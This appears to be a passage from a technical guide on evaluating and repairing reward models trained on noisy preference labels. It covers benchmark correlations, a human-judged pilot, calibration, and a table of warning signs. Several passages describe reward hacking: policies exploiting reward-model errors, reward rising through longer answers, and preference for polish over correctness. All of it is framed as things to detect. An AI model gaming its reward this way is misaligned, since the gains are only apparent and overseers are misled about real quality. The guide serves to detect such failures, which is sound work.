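A reward model can also choose the right answer for the wrong reason. Lai and colleagues compared two reward models whose accuracies differed by no more than 0.6 points on three benchmarks. A language model improved when trained with one of them, but its performance collapsed when trained with the other. The second reward model more often justified its correct verdicts with poor reasons, such as a preference for bullet points. Accuracy that counted only well-justified verdicts correlated with the final results at 0.92 to 0.96. However, Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference reasons and judged whether the reward models' reasons matched them, and an ordinary reward model gives no reasons to check.

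Public benchmarks are not enough to decide between discarding and repairing. Liu and colleagues compared 31 open reward models and found that those scoring over 90 on RewardBench did not reliably do better on newer benchmarks than those scoring about 80. One 27-billion-parameter model scored 95.0 on RewardBench and averaged 67.0 on six other benchmarks, while their own 1.7-billion-parameter Skywork model scored 90.3 and averaged 72.7. RewardBench scores can also change little when the training data is noisy. When Afsharrad and colleagues shifted graded training labels by varying amounts, the average score stayed between 0.808 and 0.846, compared with 0.843 for clean labels.

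The pilot should therefore end with people comparing answers. For each of 300 new prompts, the reward models from the two best arms can each pick the best of the same 16 answers, and a person can judge between the two picks without knowing which arm each came from. At $20 per judgement, this costs at most $6,000, and less if the models often pick the same answer. A team that plans to use reinforcement learning should also train a language model with each reward model, because reinforcement learning exploits a reward model's errors more than best-of-n selection does. A team that uses DPO can compare the trained models' answers directly.

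### Signs that a repair has gone wrong

A repair can raise average accuracy while damaging part of the model, so the team should run these checks on every arm and compare the results with the keep arm's results.

| Sign | Check |
|---|---|
| Accuracy rises only on pairs the filter kept | Score flagged and unflagged test pairs separately, using the reviewers' labels |
| The reward model increasingly prefers long answers | Compare how often it and the reviewers pick the longer response |
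| It prefers polish to correctness | Compare accuracy when the better and the worse answer is better presented |
| Its probabilities become less reliable | Group pairs by predicted probability and count how often reviewers agree |
| It gets worse on rare topics | Buy extra test pairs for those topics and score them separately |
| Reward rises but answers do not improve | Have people or an unrelated judge compare the answers |

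The last check follows a warning in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) against evaluating a language model only with the reward model used to train it. Answer length is also worth checking after training. In the *Nemotron-Cascade* experiments, training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise reward scores by making answers longer, while training with a 72-billion-parameter one kept their length much more stable.

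To check for a bias toward polish, a team can use RM-Bench, which *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) describes as a test of whether reward models put more weight on substance than on style. An older Skywork model scored 88.9% on its easy comparisons and 42.1% on its hard ones, where the worse answer looks better. Skywork's flipped pairs pass this check because they narrowed the gap between easy and hard scores from 10.5 points to 4.1.

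Calibration error, the average gap between predicted and observed preferences, can fall because a reward model has learned less. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) flipped 30% of the training labels in four datasets. Reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy, but their probabilities moved toward 50%, and on UltraFeedback calibration error fell from 0.183 to 0.086. Wen and colleagues also found that calibration error barely predicted how well the language model performed. Checking whether the reward model is overconfident or underconfident is more useful, though wrong test labels can make it look overconfident. If 20% of the labels were wrong at random, well-calibrated predictions of 90% would match only 74% of them.

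Rare topics need their own sample because a random one contains too few examples of them. If medical questions make up 2% of the data, a random test set of 400 pairs has about eight medical pairs. With 150 medical pairs, a team could detect a loss of about six points. One expert judgement per pair would cost $3,000 in total.
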